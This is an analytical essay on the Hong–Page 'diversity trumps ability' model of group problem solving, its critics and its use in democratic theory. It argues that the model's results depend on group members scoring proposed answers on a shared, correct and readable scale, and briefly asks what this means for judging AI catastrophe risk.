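# Shared Scoring of Proposed Answers: A Precondition of Diversity-Beats-Ability Models and Its Bearing on AI Catastrophe Risk

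## The Hong–Page model of group problem solving

The Hong–Page model is a mathematical model of how a group searches for the best solution to a problem. Lu Hong, of Loyola University Chicago, and Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, published its best-known version in 2004. They found that a random group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individual solvers, or, as they put it, "diversity trumps ability". The idea has strongly influenced how organisations think about teams, and political theorists have used it to argue that large, mixed groups of citizens can decide better than small groups of experts.

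One could make the same argument about the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Specialists disagree sharply about how likely that is, and it isn't obvious who should judge it. If varied groups beat groups of top performers, that is a reason to ask a wide range of people. But the finding holds only under certain assumptions, including that everyone in the group scores a proposed answer in the same, correct way.

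### Solutions, values and search rules

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, start with a set of possible solutions, X, and a value function, V, which gives each solution a number for how good it is. In their example, X contains every possible gasoline engine design and V gives the efficiency of each one. Solving the problem means finding the design with the highest V.

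No problem solver (or "agent") in the model can look at all of X at once. What an agent can find depends on its perspective and its heuristic. A perspective is the way the agent represents the possible solutions. One engineer might think of an engine as a set of dimensions, and another might think of it as a pattern of fuel and air flow. A heuristic is the agent's rule for which other solutions to look at from the present one. An engineer who always tries a slightly different compression ratio will look at only a few nearby designs out of millions.

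Eventually the agent reaches a local optimum, a design that its heuristic cannot improve on. A much better design may exist, but this agent's search won't find it. An agent with a different perspective or heuristic may see an improvement immediately, and the first agent may then be able to improve on that. So a group gets stuck only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member.

Hong and Page call differences in perspectives and heuristics "functional diversity". They distinguish it from differences in race, gender, age or training, which may go along with it but are not what the model describes. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more trouble communicating and more conflict, which the model leaves out.

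### The simulation

Hong and Page ran a computer simulation in which X is a circle of 2,000 points. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, independent of its neighbours' values. All the agents see the same circle in the same order and differ only in their heuristics. A heuristic here is an ordered list of three different whole numbers between 1 and 12, each giving a distance to look ahead clockwise. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such lists, and so 1,320 possible agents.

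Hong and Page illustrate the search with an agent whose list is (1, 4, 11), on a smaller circle of 200 points. The agent starts at point 194 and looks one step ahead, at 195. If 195 is worse, the agent stays where it is and looks four steps ahead, at 198. If 198 is better, the agent moves there and uses the next number on its list, looking eleven steps ahead, past point 200, at point 9. If point 9 is better still, the agent moves there, returns to the start of its list and looks at point 10. It continues until none of its three numbers leads to a better point.

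An agent's ability is the average value of the points where it stops, across all possible starting points. Hong and Page ranked all the agents by ability and formed one group from the ten best and another from ten chosen at random. In each group, the first agent searched until it could find no better point, the second continued from where the first had stopped, and so on around the group until no agent could find an improvement.

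The agents' individual scores differ very little. In a run that Hong and Page describe as representative, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Working alone, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 and ten randomly chosen agents averaged 85.6. Working together, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7. The averages over 50 trials show the same pattern. "Diversity" in the table is the share of positions at which two agents' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in a group.

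| Setting | Best agents: score | Random agents: score | Best agents: diversity | Random agents: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| Twenty agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| Ten agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The gap of two points out of 100 is small, but it isn't noise, because the standard deviations for ten agents with steps up to 12 are 0.020 and 0.007. The gap narrows in groups of twenty because the supply of heuristics is fixed, so a bigger "best" group has to include more varied agents.

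In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation with steps up to 20 and printed the members of a best group and a random group. Her lists make it fairly clear that the best agents lose because they have fewer different step lengths among them. The ten best agents had only ten, because on any given landscape a few step lengths happen to work well and the top agents share them. The ten random agents had nineteen. A relay stops only at a point that beats every point the group can look at from there. On a random landscape, a point that beats ten others has an average value of about 91.7, and one that beats nineteen others averages about 95.2. These figures are rough, since searches tend to end at the higher peaks, but they are close to the reported scores of 93.52 and 96.08.

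### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. Here they set aside the details of perspectives and heuristics. An agent is simply a function φ that takes any starting solution x to the solution φ(x) where the agent stops. Its ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over the possible starting points. V has a single highest point, the optimum. The theorem then needs four conditions:

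- Every agent is competent, in the sense that it never ends at a worse solution than the one it started from.
- The problem is difficult: no agent reaches the optimum from every starting point.
- The agents are diverse: for every solution except the optimum, at least one agent moves on from it.
- One agent is better than all the others.

Given these conditions, Hong and Page proved that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn agents do better together than the N₁ best agents from a separate random draw of N. Thompson found that the theorem also requires that no two solutions have the same value, a condition Hong and Page had left out. Without it, agents can move back and forth between tied solutions and never improve.

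The proof rests on two ideas. The first is that a large random group almost certainly has no shared sticking point except the optimum. By the diversity condition, for any other solution there is some agent who moves on from it, and each random draw has at least some small chance m of producing that agent. The chance that n random agents all stop there is therefore at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since X is finite, the chance that they all stop at any non-optimal solution also shrinks towards zero.

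The other idea is that the best agents become copies of one another. Hong and Page draw agents from a fixed pool of types, and the same type can come up repeatedly. In a large enough draw, the single best type comes up more than N₁ times, so the N₁ best agents are all that type. A copy that takes over from the original stops in the same place, so the group does no better than one agent, which by the difficulty condition sometimes misses the optimum.

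Thompson illustrates this with a die. Each face stands for one of six types of agent, with type 1 the best. Fifty throws produce the random group, which will almost certainly include every type (the chance of missing one is below one in a thousand). The best fifty agents from 10,000 throws will all be type 1.

A tiny example that meets all the conditions comes from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. It has four solutions and three agents:

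| Solution | Value | Agent 1 stops at | Agent 2 stops at | Agent 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Agent 1 is the best, with an average of 3/4. The other two average 11/16 each. Agent 1 cannot improve on b, but agent 2 can turn b into c, and agent 1 can then turn c into d. Together they always reach the optimum.

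### Is the result trivial?

Thompson thinks the theorem has almost no content. The conditions already guarantee that the full set of agents always finds the optimum and that the best agent sometimes doesn't. Copies of the best agent do no better than one, so the full set beats any number of them. The probability theory only ensures that the "random" group contains the full set and that the "best" group contains only copies of the best agent. This seems to be an accurate description of the proof.

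She also denies that the theorem explains the simulation. The simulation usually breaks the diversity condition, because every agent stops at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest point lies within reach ahead of it. With steps up to 20 on a circle of 2,000 points, the chance that it does is about one in a hundred.

Romaniega objects most strongly to the model's use of identical copies. In the model, a million Einsteins do no better than one, because each starts where the last one stopped and has nothing to add. Real people would divide up the work, or get further with more time. If the best group has to consist of different agents, the theorem no longer holds. Hong and Page introduced their result with a firm that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 top scorers and 20 people picked at random, but the theorem in effect compares one top scorer with a group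 large enough to contain everyone it needs. Hong and Page answer that the identical agents are an artefact of the simplified version with finitely many solutions, and that in the general version the best agents are similar but not necessarily the same. Romaniega replies that the general version gets this similarity by assuming that the best agents cluster together.

The objection about copies does not apply to the simulation, since its ten best agents are all different. Its weakness is that these "best" agents were mostly lucky. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues split the circle in half and found that an agent's score on one half explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on the other. This is expected when every point has an independent random value, because no step length is better than another in general.

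So Holman and colleagues made the landscape smoother. They gave random values to points some distance apart and filled in the points between them with intermediate values. Ability then carried over from one half of the circle to the other, and the random group's advantage disappeared once the landscape was smooth enough. With groups of nine and steps up to 12, random groups still won on slightly smoothed landscapes, the two kinds of group were about equal at a smoothing level of 4, and the best agents won from there up to 20, the highest level in that test. Random groups won over a wider range of smoothing levels when agents could take longer steps, or when they searched in a "tournament", where all the agents start from the same point and the group moves to the best point anyone finds. In many of the settings, mixed groups of strong and random agents did best.

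I think this is the most serious of the three objections because it implies that the result should fail when some people have expertise that carries over from one part of a problem to another.

It also fits Page's view that these landscapes represent how well the agents understand the problem. A completely random landscape represents agents who don't understand it at all.

Thompson disagrees with Holman and colleagues about whether diversity causes the random group's success. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity score and found that they did worse than the typical random group, so she credits randomness instead. Holman and colleagues also built maximally diverse groups, and theirs beat the random groups at the original settings. The results probably differ because they meant different things by diversity. Under Hong and Page's measure, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are completely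 different agents, although they look ahead by the same three distances. Holman and colleagues avoided repeating step lengths across the group, which helps a relay. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

Defenders of the model mostly concede these points and make a more modest claim. Conor Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, points out that the model at least refutes the idea that the best individuals must make the best team. He guesses that a random selection of NBA players in 2003 would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, then the best player in the league, because somebody on the random team would have passed the ball and played defence. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We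 Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but argues that it contains a real mechanism he calls "baton-passing", in which one person gets stuck and another carries on from there.

Romaniega's own example supports them. His claim that no group without agent 1 can outperform agent 1 is true if all that counts is reaching d from somewhere new, but false on Hong and Page's measure, average value. From a, agent 3 moves to b and agent 2 moves on to c, and the pair averages 13/16 against agent 1's 12/16. Two weaker agents beat the strongest one without its help, which is more than the theorem's proof needs and closer to what first interested people in the result.

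### From problem solving to democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, uses the result to argue for democracy. She takes from Hong and Page the claim that when people solve a problem by discussion, variety in how they think matters more than how able each of them is. She adds that the easiest way to get this variety is to include more people, even if that lowers the group's average ability, a claim she calls "Numbers Trumps Ability". Where a group is too large for everyone to talk, she would rather choose representatives by lottery than by election, because a lottery preserves the variety. She illustrates the value of discussion with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that persuades the rest to acquit the defendant. For voting, she relies on a separate result about combining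 predictions.

Landemore's argument relies on the parts of the model that its critics attack. Holman and colleagues' results on smoother landscapes suggest that if some people have expertise that carries over from one problem to the next, a group should include at least some of them. Landemore answers that in politics nobody can know in advance which expertise will matter. She recalls that the Athenians let only experts speak about how to build a ship, but invited everyone to speak about the public good. In a footnote, she adds that voters can also handle technical matters such as economic policy, provided they have time to deliberate first.

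AI catastrophe risk resembles both the ship and the public good. Part of it is engineering, such as whether developers can control a system more capable than they are. Part of it concerns how companies and governments will behave under pressure, and what dangers a society should accept. Nobody is an expert in all of this, and Landemore expects a large and varied group to do better than a select few in such cases. Her argument would therefore favour asking many kinds of people rather than leaving the question to AI researchers. However, the jurors in the film could review the evidence together until they all saw that the case for guilt had failed. The agents on Hong and Page's circle have an even easier task, because each can see the exact value of any point it looks at.

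## What the model assumes about scoring proposed answers

Although the agents on the circle are poor at finding good points, they can always tell which of two points is better. They use this ability at every step of the search, because an agent moves only to a point with a higher V. When an agent passes its point on, the rules give the next agent no way to refuse it or ask to go back, and the next agent would have no reason to, since it sees the same values. The group stops only where none of its members can find a better point, so every group in the model ends in unanimous agreement.

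Hong and Page got much the same results whether the agents searched in turn or all at once. Searching all at once requires even more scoring, because the group may have several candidates and must pick the best.

The theorem does not represent scoring explicitly, since it defines an agent only as a function φ from starting points to stopping points. Scoring enters through the condition that no agent ever ends at a worse solution than the one it started from, or V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x. An agent that starts at the optimum, x*, must therefore stop at a solution worth at least V(x*). Only x* is worth that much, so φ(x*) = x*, and every agent that reaches the best solution stays there. An agent that sometimes mistook a worse solution for a better one, and moved to it, would break the condition however well it searched.

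### Searching and judging

Hong and Page represent each agent as a pair (M, A), where M is its perspective and A is its heuristic, and say this pair captures the agent's problem-solving ability. V is part of the problem rather than the pair, and every agent working on the problem faces the same V.

Agents can therefore differ only in where they look. An engineer who thinks in dimensions will come up with different designs from one who thinks in flow patterns, but any given engine has the same efficiency for both. In the published simulation, only the heuristics differ. Hong and Page say in a footnote that they got similar results in experiments on a different problem, where the agents shared a heuristic and had different perspectives. They report no experiments in which the agents disagreed about V.

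Searching means coming up with candidate answers, and judging means ranking proposed answers. "Ability" in "diversity trumps ability" refers only to searching. The best and worst agents on the circle could read the value of a point equally well.

Outside the model, a lot of what people call expertise is judgment. An experienced editor may write no better than her authors but be much better at telling which of two drafts to print. She would have no advantage in the model, because everyone in it judges equally well. A firm that hired random applicants instead of the top scorers would probably lose some judgment as well as some search ability, but Hong and Page's comparison includes only the lost search ability.

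Some accounts of cognitive diversity include differences in how people judge proposals. Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, follows Page's 2007 book in counting four kinds of diversity: perspectives, heuristics, interpretations (ways of sorting things into categories) and predictive models (ways of inferring cause and effect). Two neighbours who both want less crime but disagree about its causes will expect different results from the same proposal and so score it differently. Landemore acknowledges that deliberation involves prediction as well as problem solving, but she leaves prediction out of this paper. Her definition of diversity is therefore wider than the one used in Hong and Page's result.

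### Four conditions

Shared scoring combines several requirements, and a group can meet some without meeting the others. To state them exactly, let Vᵢ(x) be the score solution x would get by agent i's own standard if the agent knew everything relevant about x, and let V(x) be the true value of x.

- Same scale: all agents rank candidates alike. For any agents i and j and any candidates x and y, Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) exactly when Vⱼ(x) > Vⱼ(y).
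- Correct scale: the true ranking is present in the group. For at least one agent i, Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) exactly when V(x) > V(y).
- Readable on proposal: when somebody puts a candidate forward, each agent can work out its score by that agent's own standard, correctly and at little cost, in time to decide whether to adopt it.
- Common menu: every agent understands every candidate well enough to go on searching from it.

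The correct-scale condition requires only one agent to have the true ranking because, if every agent had to have it, they would already agree and the same-scale condition would add nothing. Together, the two conditions imply that every agent ranks correctly. To search, an agent needs to know which of two designs is better, but not by how much.

A small example can fail any one of the four conditions while meeting the other three. Suppose agents 1 and 2 from Romaniega's four-solution example are engineers, and a, b, c and d are engine designs. Their firm wants efficiency, and each design is more efficient than the one before but also costs more. If all four conditions hold, engineer 1 improves a to b, engineer 2 improves b to c, and engineer 1 improves c to d.

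Suppose first that engineer 1 ranks designs by efficiency, which is the right ranking, and engineer 2 ranks them by cheapness. Both understand all the drawings and can read either figure off a data sheet. But when engineer 1 offers b as an improvement on a, engineer 2 sees a more expensive engine and thinks it is worse, because they score designs on different scales.

If both now rank the designs by cheapness, they stay at a, the worst of the four, even though they agree about every pair, read the prices without error and understand the drawings. They are using the wrong scale, and because they never disagree, they would not learn this from their discussion.

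Next, suppose both engineers rank engines by efficiency, but an engine's efficiency depends on how it wears and becomes apparent only after five years of running. When Engineer 1 proposes b, neither can tell whether it is better than a, so b is not readable on proposal. One of the two is in fact better, and the engineers would agree on which if they could see each engine's efficiency.

Finally, suppose the engineers have a test bench that immediately shows the true efficiency of any design, but they lack a common menu of designs. Engineer 1 describes her engines as tables of dimensions, which engineer 2, who thinks in flow patterns, can't understand. The bench shows that b beats a, and engineer 2 accepts this. But he can't apply his own search rule to a design he doesn't understand, so nobody finds c.

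Hong and Page raise this last difficulty themselves. Their concluding remarks list communication among the things the model ignores, and add that solvers with diverse perspectives "may have trouble understanding solutions identified by other agents". They suggest that firms may want to hire people with similar perspectives and different heuristics, who can talk to each other easily and still search in different places. That is sensible advice, but it gives up diverse perspectives, one of the two sources of diversity, to keep a common set of possible answers. The problem doesn't arise in the simulation because all its agents have the same perspective.

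The theorem requires slightly less than the four conditions. An agent could misrank two designs that it never has to compare, and the proof would still hold. This makes little difference in practice, because nobody knows before a discussion which designs the agents will have to compare.

### Who stated the assumption and who left it out

Hong and Page state the value function openly, beginning their description of the model with problem solvers who "attempt to maximize a function V", but they treat it as part of the set-up. When they summarise the theorem, they mention the value function in one sentence and then number four assumptions about the agents and the problem: competence, difficulty, diversity and a unique best agent. A reader checking whether the theorem applied to a real committee would naturally go through the numbered assumptions.

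Page's later versions for a wider audience, which Romaniega quotes, also have four conditions. The problem must be difficult. Every solver's local optima must be possible to list, which Page takes to mean that the solvers are all smart. For any solution short of the best, some of the solvers must be able to improve on it. The teams must be reasonably large and come from a large pool. None of these conditions covers how the solvers score each other's proposals. The idea of a single "global optimum" presupposes a single ranking, but readers have to infer this.

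Landemore's conference paper *Democratic Reason* (2009) gives Page's four conditions in a note, again without the value function. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) argues more broadly that the informal statements of the theorem written for democratic theorists are inaccurate and have led to some misguided criticism of it.

Landemore's 2012 paper on inclusiveness is more explicit. Shortly before listing the conditions, she writes that any proposed solution "can be evaluated accurately at a minimal cost". She calls this assuming an "oracle", which could be a machine, a person or an inner intuition from which the group learns what a proposal is worth. She compares it to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that in a good discussion the better argument wins by its own force. She adds that where the values of the possible solutions are unknown, problem solving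 looks much like prediction. She later argues that each of the four conditions is fairly reasonable, but the oracle isn't one of them, and she gives no similar defence of it.

She does bring part of it back when she explains the diversity condition. She writes that although the participants think very differently, every one of them must find the right answer "obvious" once somebody points it out. This claims too much about the model, because an agent standing on the highest point of the circle doesn't know that it is the highest. It knows only that none of the points it can look at is higher, which is also true at any of its local optima. Her description also leaves out that a relay needs agents to recognise improvements that are not the best solution. The two engineers reach d only because they can tell that b beats a and that c beats b.

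Landemore illustrates the theorem with three French députés, or members of parliament, choosing a city for a pilot programme. She gives each city an objective value out of ten: Marseille 7, Paris 8, Grenoble 9 and Caen 10. The député from Calvados proposes Marseille. His colleague from Corrèze answers that Paris would be better, and he has to agree. The third député points out that Paris is expensive and suggests Grenoble, and the député from Calvados then remembers Caen, which is also less polluted. The députés accept each new proposal immediately, as if they could see Landemore's scores. None of them says that cost matters less than size, or doubts that Caen is less polluted.

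Landemore's other example is real and meets the four conditions less neatly. Residents of Wooster Square, in New Haven, Connecticut, met to discuss muggings on a nearby bridge. The police had posted a car there in the evenings, but the muggers waited until it had gone. Someone suggested lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult, and another participant thought of solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, and someone else proposed asking for federal stimulus funds. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and as of November 2010 she knew of no further muggings on the bridge.

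In Landemore's telling, everybody wanted a safer neighbourhood, so they scored proposals on the same scale. She adds in a footnote that people who weighed cost and effectiveness differently would first have had to agree on what they were trying to achieve. The residents also understood the same set of options, since anyone can understand a lamp. But they could not judge a proposal's full value by themselves. They needed the technician to tell them that electric lights were impractical and the accountant to tell them what the city could afford. With that help, they could judge a proposal's cost and feasibility when it was made, but nobody at the meeting could check whether lamps would reduce crime, which mattered most. Landemore writes that the chosen policy was obviously the best of those they had explored, but also that only its long-run effect on crime can validate it.

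Critics have noticed the assumption too, but most have concentrated on other things. Romaniega gives each solver its own value function, so he needs an explicit assumption that they are all the same. He lists this assumption first, calls it "Unique problem", and remarks that standard political philosophy doesn't share it. But he declines to attack it, because every model idealises and one could defend this assumption the way physicists defend frictionless surfaces. His list of what Page's popular version leaves out includes the condition that no solver ever makes a solution worse, which covers part of the scoring assumption, but it doesn't include the common value function.

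He asks how anyone could check the theorem's conditions on V when V can't be observed. For example, if a jury is trying an innocent defendant, what is the value of convicting him of one combination of crimes compared with another? We might find out how each juror ranks the verdicts, but the theorem needs a single ranking for the whole group.

He also argues that Landemore contradicts herself. The theorem's conditions imply that a large enough random group always reaches the right answer unanimously, and she defends those conditions while writing elsewhere that deliberation rarely produces unanimity. She could reply that the model is an ideal that real groups only approach. That reply seems fair for a group whose members sometimes misjudge a proposal, but less fair for a group whose members want different things.

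Holman and colleagues also list perfect scoring among the modelling choices. They write that the agents always determine correctly whether their next step is an improvement, and never move to a lower point, either by mistake or to explore. They regard this as one simplification among several. Their smoothing experiments change the shape of the landscape and leave the scoring as it was, so the agents search better on a smooth landscape but still judge each step perfectly.

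The sharpest criticism of this assumption comes from Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*. Using a word from Landemore's paper, he calls it the "oracle assumption" and argues that relying on it leads her to underestimate how complex political problems are. He then builds a model of deliberation without it.

Researchers still don't routinely examine this assumption. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft, Landemore and Sakai (2024) set out to review two decades of work on the model, starting from 2,662 publications that cite it. They restate the assumption in passing, as agents' ability to recognise the best solution once they see it. Their five research questions cover the best mix of participants, the definitions of ability and diversity, the role of random selection, and whether numbers trump ability, but not how the agents score a proposal.

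They address this indirectly by picturing politics as a cave that runs from dark places, where nobody knows the probabilities, to better-lit ones, where experts do well. They place self-evident truth outside the cave, and so outside politics. They may mean truths that are obvious before anyone argues for them, rather than answers that become obvious once somebody has proposed them. But if the second kind is also rare in politics, then the agents in the model score answers under conditions that politics rarely offers.

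## What happens when agents score the same proposal differently

Romaniega's four-solution example can show how one scoring error affects a group. Its solutions a, b, c and d are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. When all three agents score correctly, they always reach d, because agent 2 gets them past b and agent 1 gets them past c. Agent 3 can only move them from a to b.

Now suppose that agent 3 wrongly ranks c above d, and proposes c whenever the group is at d. It judges every other pair correctly, and the other two agents make no mistakes. The group now needs a rule for settling disagreements, and the outcome depends on which rule it has. Hong and Page's groups didn't need such a rule because their agents never disagreed.

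If any member can move the group alone, the group never stops, because agent 1 moves it from c to d, agent 3 moves it back, and this repeats. If all three must agree to every move, the group stops at c, because agent 3 refuses to move to d. If two votes out of three are enough, agents 1 and 2 outvote agent 3 and the group reaches d. But if agent 2 makes the same mistake as agent 3, those two outvote agent 1. The group then stops at c, and it leaves d even if it starts there.

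The table gives the average value of the group's final solution over the four starting points. Agent 1 alone scores 12/16.

| Rule for accepting a move | Nobody errs | Agent 3 ranks c above d | Agents 2 and 3 rank c above d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member may move the group | 16/16 | never stops | never stops |
| All three must agree | 16/16 | 13/16 | 13/16 |
| Two of the three must agree | 16/16 | 16/16 | 12/16 |

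In the original model, adding a member only adds ways of searching. Here each member also has a vote or a veto, so the result depends on how many members judge correctly. If two of three members judge badly, majority rule leaves the group no better off than its best member alone.

It also matters which member is wrong. If only agent 1 ranks c above d, the other two would vote for d, but nobody proposes it. Only agent 1 can find d from c, and it doesn't propose solutions it thinks are worse.

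Errors can also add up over a long relay. Suppose each agent judges any given pair correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, and the group never reconsiders a rejected move. Going from a to d takes three moves. An agent that finds a move must judge it correctly before proposing it, and then enough of the others must agree. The group reaches d about 77% of the time if two votes are enough, but only 39% if all three agents must agree. Hong and Page's random groups win because they can keep going where the best agents stop, so they probably face more of these decisions.

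### When people want different things

Agent 3 makes a mistake, but people also score proposals differently because they want different things. In a 2014 exchange in *Critical Review*, one critic argued that differences in values undermine Landemore's case for democracy. People who judge by different standards, like the two engineers, may reject each other's improvements, so the discussion can stop long before the group has used all its ways of searching. The outcome then depends more on how well people do individually, which favours a group of experts.

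Suppose we change the four-solution example so that agent 3 agrees that d is the best solution but prefers b to c, because it cares about something the others don't. If all three agents must agree to every move, a group at b can't leave, because agent 3 rejects c and no agent can move directly from b to d. A group that starts at a also stops at b, while one that starts at c still reaches d. Agent 1 stops at the same places on its own, so the other two members add nothing and the group averages 3/4, even though everybody agrees on the best answer.

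The critic grants that this need not happen. Someone may make another proposal that both sides prefer, and the discussion can then continue. A disagreeing group may also end up with several proposals, all better than anything the experts found.

People who share the same values can still disagree about a proposal. They may disagree about the facts, such as what effects it will have, or they may agree about the physical facts but disagree about what kinds of things exist. The critic's example is abortion. Two people can agree on when a fetus begins to feel pain, and on what matters morally, and still disagree about whether a fetus is the kind of thing that has rights. Landemore offers her argument for questions that people can check with their senses, and they can't check whether a fetus has rights that way.

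When people disagree about facts, at least one of them is wrong. The critic thinks that the diversity-beats-ability result can survive such errors if they are not very large and people correct some of them by talking. But a small error can still cause a large loss, because a step matters for where it leads as well as for its own gain. Suppose c were worth only 0.51, barely more than b's 0.5, and agent 3 confused the two. Under unanimity, the group would stay at b and never find d, which is worth twice as much as b.

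Landemore's main reply is that she deliberately sets deep conflicts of value aside. She uses a simplified model to compare forms of government, varying only the number of people who decide. She also says that people don't need to know the exact value of each proposal, as long as their estimates are close. At the time, she was working with the economist Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde on a more complex model that would include differences in values.

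She has also suggested voting as a practical way around the problem. A group that disagrees could adopt one proposal, or one set of standards, for now and continue deliberating from there. She cites a similar idea from the political theorist Robert Goodin, that people can agree to treat certain beliefs as true for now, as scientists do with a hypothesis they are testing. Voting would work in the example above, since agents 1 and 2 would outvote agent 3, the group would move to c, and agent 1 would then find d.

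The critic has two objections to provisional votes. The first is path dependence, which means that where the group ends up depends on its earlier choices. If it votes for the wrong proposal, it may never find the best one. The second is complexity. To be safe, the group would have to remember every provisional choice so that it could go back and try the alternative. That would take a great deal of time in a discussion with many disagreements.

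Path dependence can also help. In *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives*, Albert and Csaszar (2026) simulated firms that judge each strategy by both its profit and its social benefit. They used an NK model, a standard simulation in which each option is a list of yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. Under "Alternate", one of the five search rules they compared, a firm improved one score until it got stuck, then switched to improving the other. These firms often did at least as well on profit as firms that pursued only profit, and they did better on social benefit. Switching scores moved them away from a local optimum, sometimes to a strategy from which they could improve further.

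A group whose members took turns to judge by their own standards might gain in the same way. If agent 3 prefers b to c and any member may move the group, agent 3 will sometimes move it back from c to b. But if the members act in random order, agent 1 will eventually get a turn at c and move the group to d, where everyone is content to stay. So differences in values don't always end a search early, and a lot depends on whether members who disagree can block each other's moves or only undo them. Albert and Csaszar's firms also have advantages that a group may lack, since each firm is a single decision-maker that accepts both goals and reads both scores without error.

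Romaniega notes that the example of agents who agree only about the best solution resembles a position in political philosophy. John Rawls held that people who reason well and in good faith will still have different ideas of a good life, which he called "reasonable pluralism". In the model's terms, as Romaniega reads him, reasonable people may have different value functions but rank the same solution highest. Gerald Gaus went further and argued that reasonable people also disagree about justice itself. They would rank proposals by different standards, and there is no reason to expect them to choose the same one.

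If Gaus is right, the group has no common solution to converge on. When any member may move the group, and the members search well enough, someone will always prefer a different solution. When everyone must agree, the group can stop at any member's favorite solution, because that member will reject every alternative. The answer then depends heavily on the starting point and the voting rule.

This leads to the critic's other objection, that without a common value function it isn't clear what "better" means. If people rank the solutions differently, the random group may win by one person's standards and the experts by another's. The exception is a proposal that is best by everybody's standards, which some political questions may have. On other questions, someone told that democracy gives better answers can reasonably ask whose standards were used.

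### A theorem in which ability wins

Romaniega used disagreement to prove a theorem he calls "Ability trumps diversity", which reaches the opposite conclusion to Hong and Page's. In his version, members speak in random order. If one member moves the group to a new solution and the next speaker moves it straight back, he counts this as a disagreement, the discussion ends, and the group keeps the solution it had before the first move. In the four-solution example, agent 1 takes the group from c to d and agent 3 takes it back, which in effect vetoes the move and leaves the group with c.

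The theorem compares two groups. In the able group, no member ever makes a solution worse. From some starting points, every member goes directly to the best solution, and this represents the expertise they share. From each of the other points, exactly one member can make progress, and these points are divided fairly evenly among the members. In the diverse group, different members can make progress from almost every point, and between them they can reach every better solution. But at one point short of the optimum, one member moves to a worse solution. Romaniega proves that the able group reaches the optimum with probability one, while the diverse group sometimes ends in a disagreement around the misjudged point.

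Much of this follows from how Romaniega defines the groups. The able group has everything that made Hong and Page's random group infallible, because its members never err and one of them can always make progress. It is still diverse in their sense, though less so than before. The diverse group includes a member who errs, and his conditions don't guarantee that anyone can improve on the point where the error happens. So he compares a group that is perfect by assumption with one that isn't. He proves that the diverse group's average falls short of the maximum, but the gap could be tiny.

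The result also depends heavily on the rule that a single reversal ends the discussion. If the group voted on each move, the majority would overrule the one mistaken member, and the diverse group could fail only if nobody could improve on that one point.

Romaniega uses his theorem to show that the framework can give either conclusion, depending on the assumptions. He doesn't claim that the theorem describes real societies. He argues that his assumptions are at least as plausible as Hong and Page's because they allow disagreement and don't need identical copies of the best agent, and he seems right about this. He also uses the theorem to dispute Landemore's claim that one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome" and will at most delay it. Agent 3 is such a voice. It does no lasting harm if the other two agents can outvote it, but if they need its consent, the group loses the best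 solution.

### Choosing among proposals with unreliable scores

Scoring can also be unreliable without anybody being consistently wrong. Suppose a group comes up with ten proposals, whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. The group doesn't see these values. It sees a score for each proposal, which is the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The error is whatever remains after the members have pooled their judgments. The group then chooses the proposal with the highest score, and the expected true value of its choice is

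μ + 1.54 · s² / √(s² + σ²).

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), so the winning score is on average 1.54 · √(s² + σ²) above μ. On average, a fraction s² / (s² + σ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. Multiplying the average lead by this fraction gives the formula.

A diverse group might have μ = 0 and s = 1, and an able group μ = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The able group's proposals are better on average but more alike.

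| Size of the scoring error (σ) | Diverse group | Able group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

When scoring is perfect, the diverse group wins because its best proposal is usually better than anything the able group has. As scoring errors grow, the diverse group has more trouble identifying that proposal. The able group loses less because a randomly chosen proposal from that group is worth 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for the diverse group.

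The diverse group can judge proposals fairly badly before it loses its lead. The two groups tie at σ = 2, where the correlation between the diverse group's scores and the true values is only about 0.45. With a hundred proposals instead of ten, the diverse group is still ahead at σ = 3, by 0.79 to 0.71. So diversity can help in this example without perfectly shared scoring, but the scores have to be reasonably informative.

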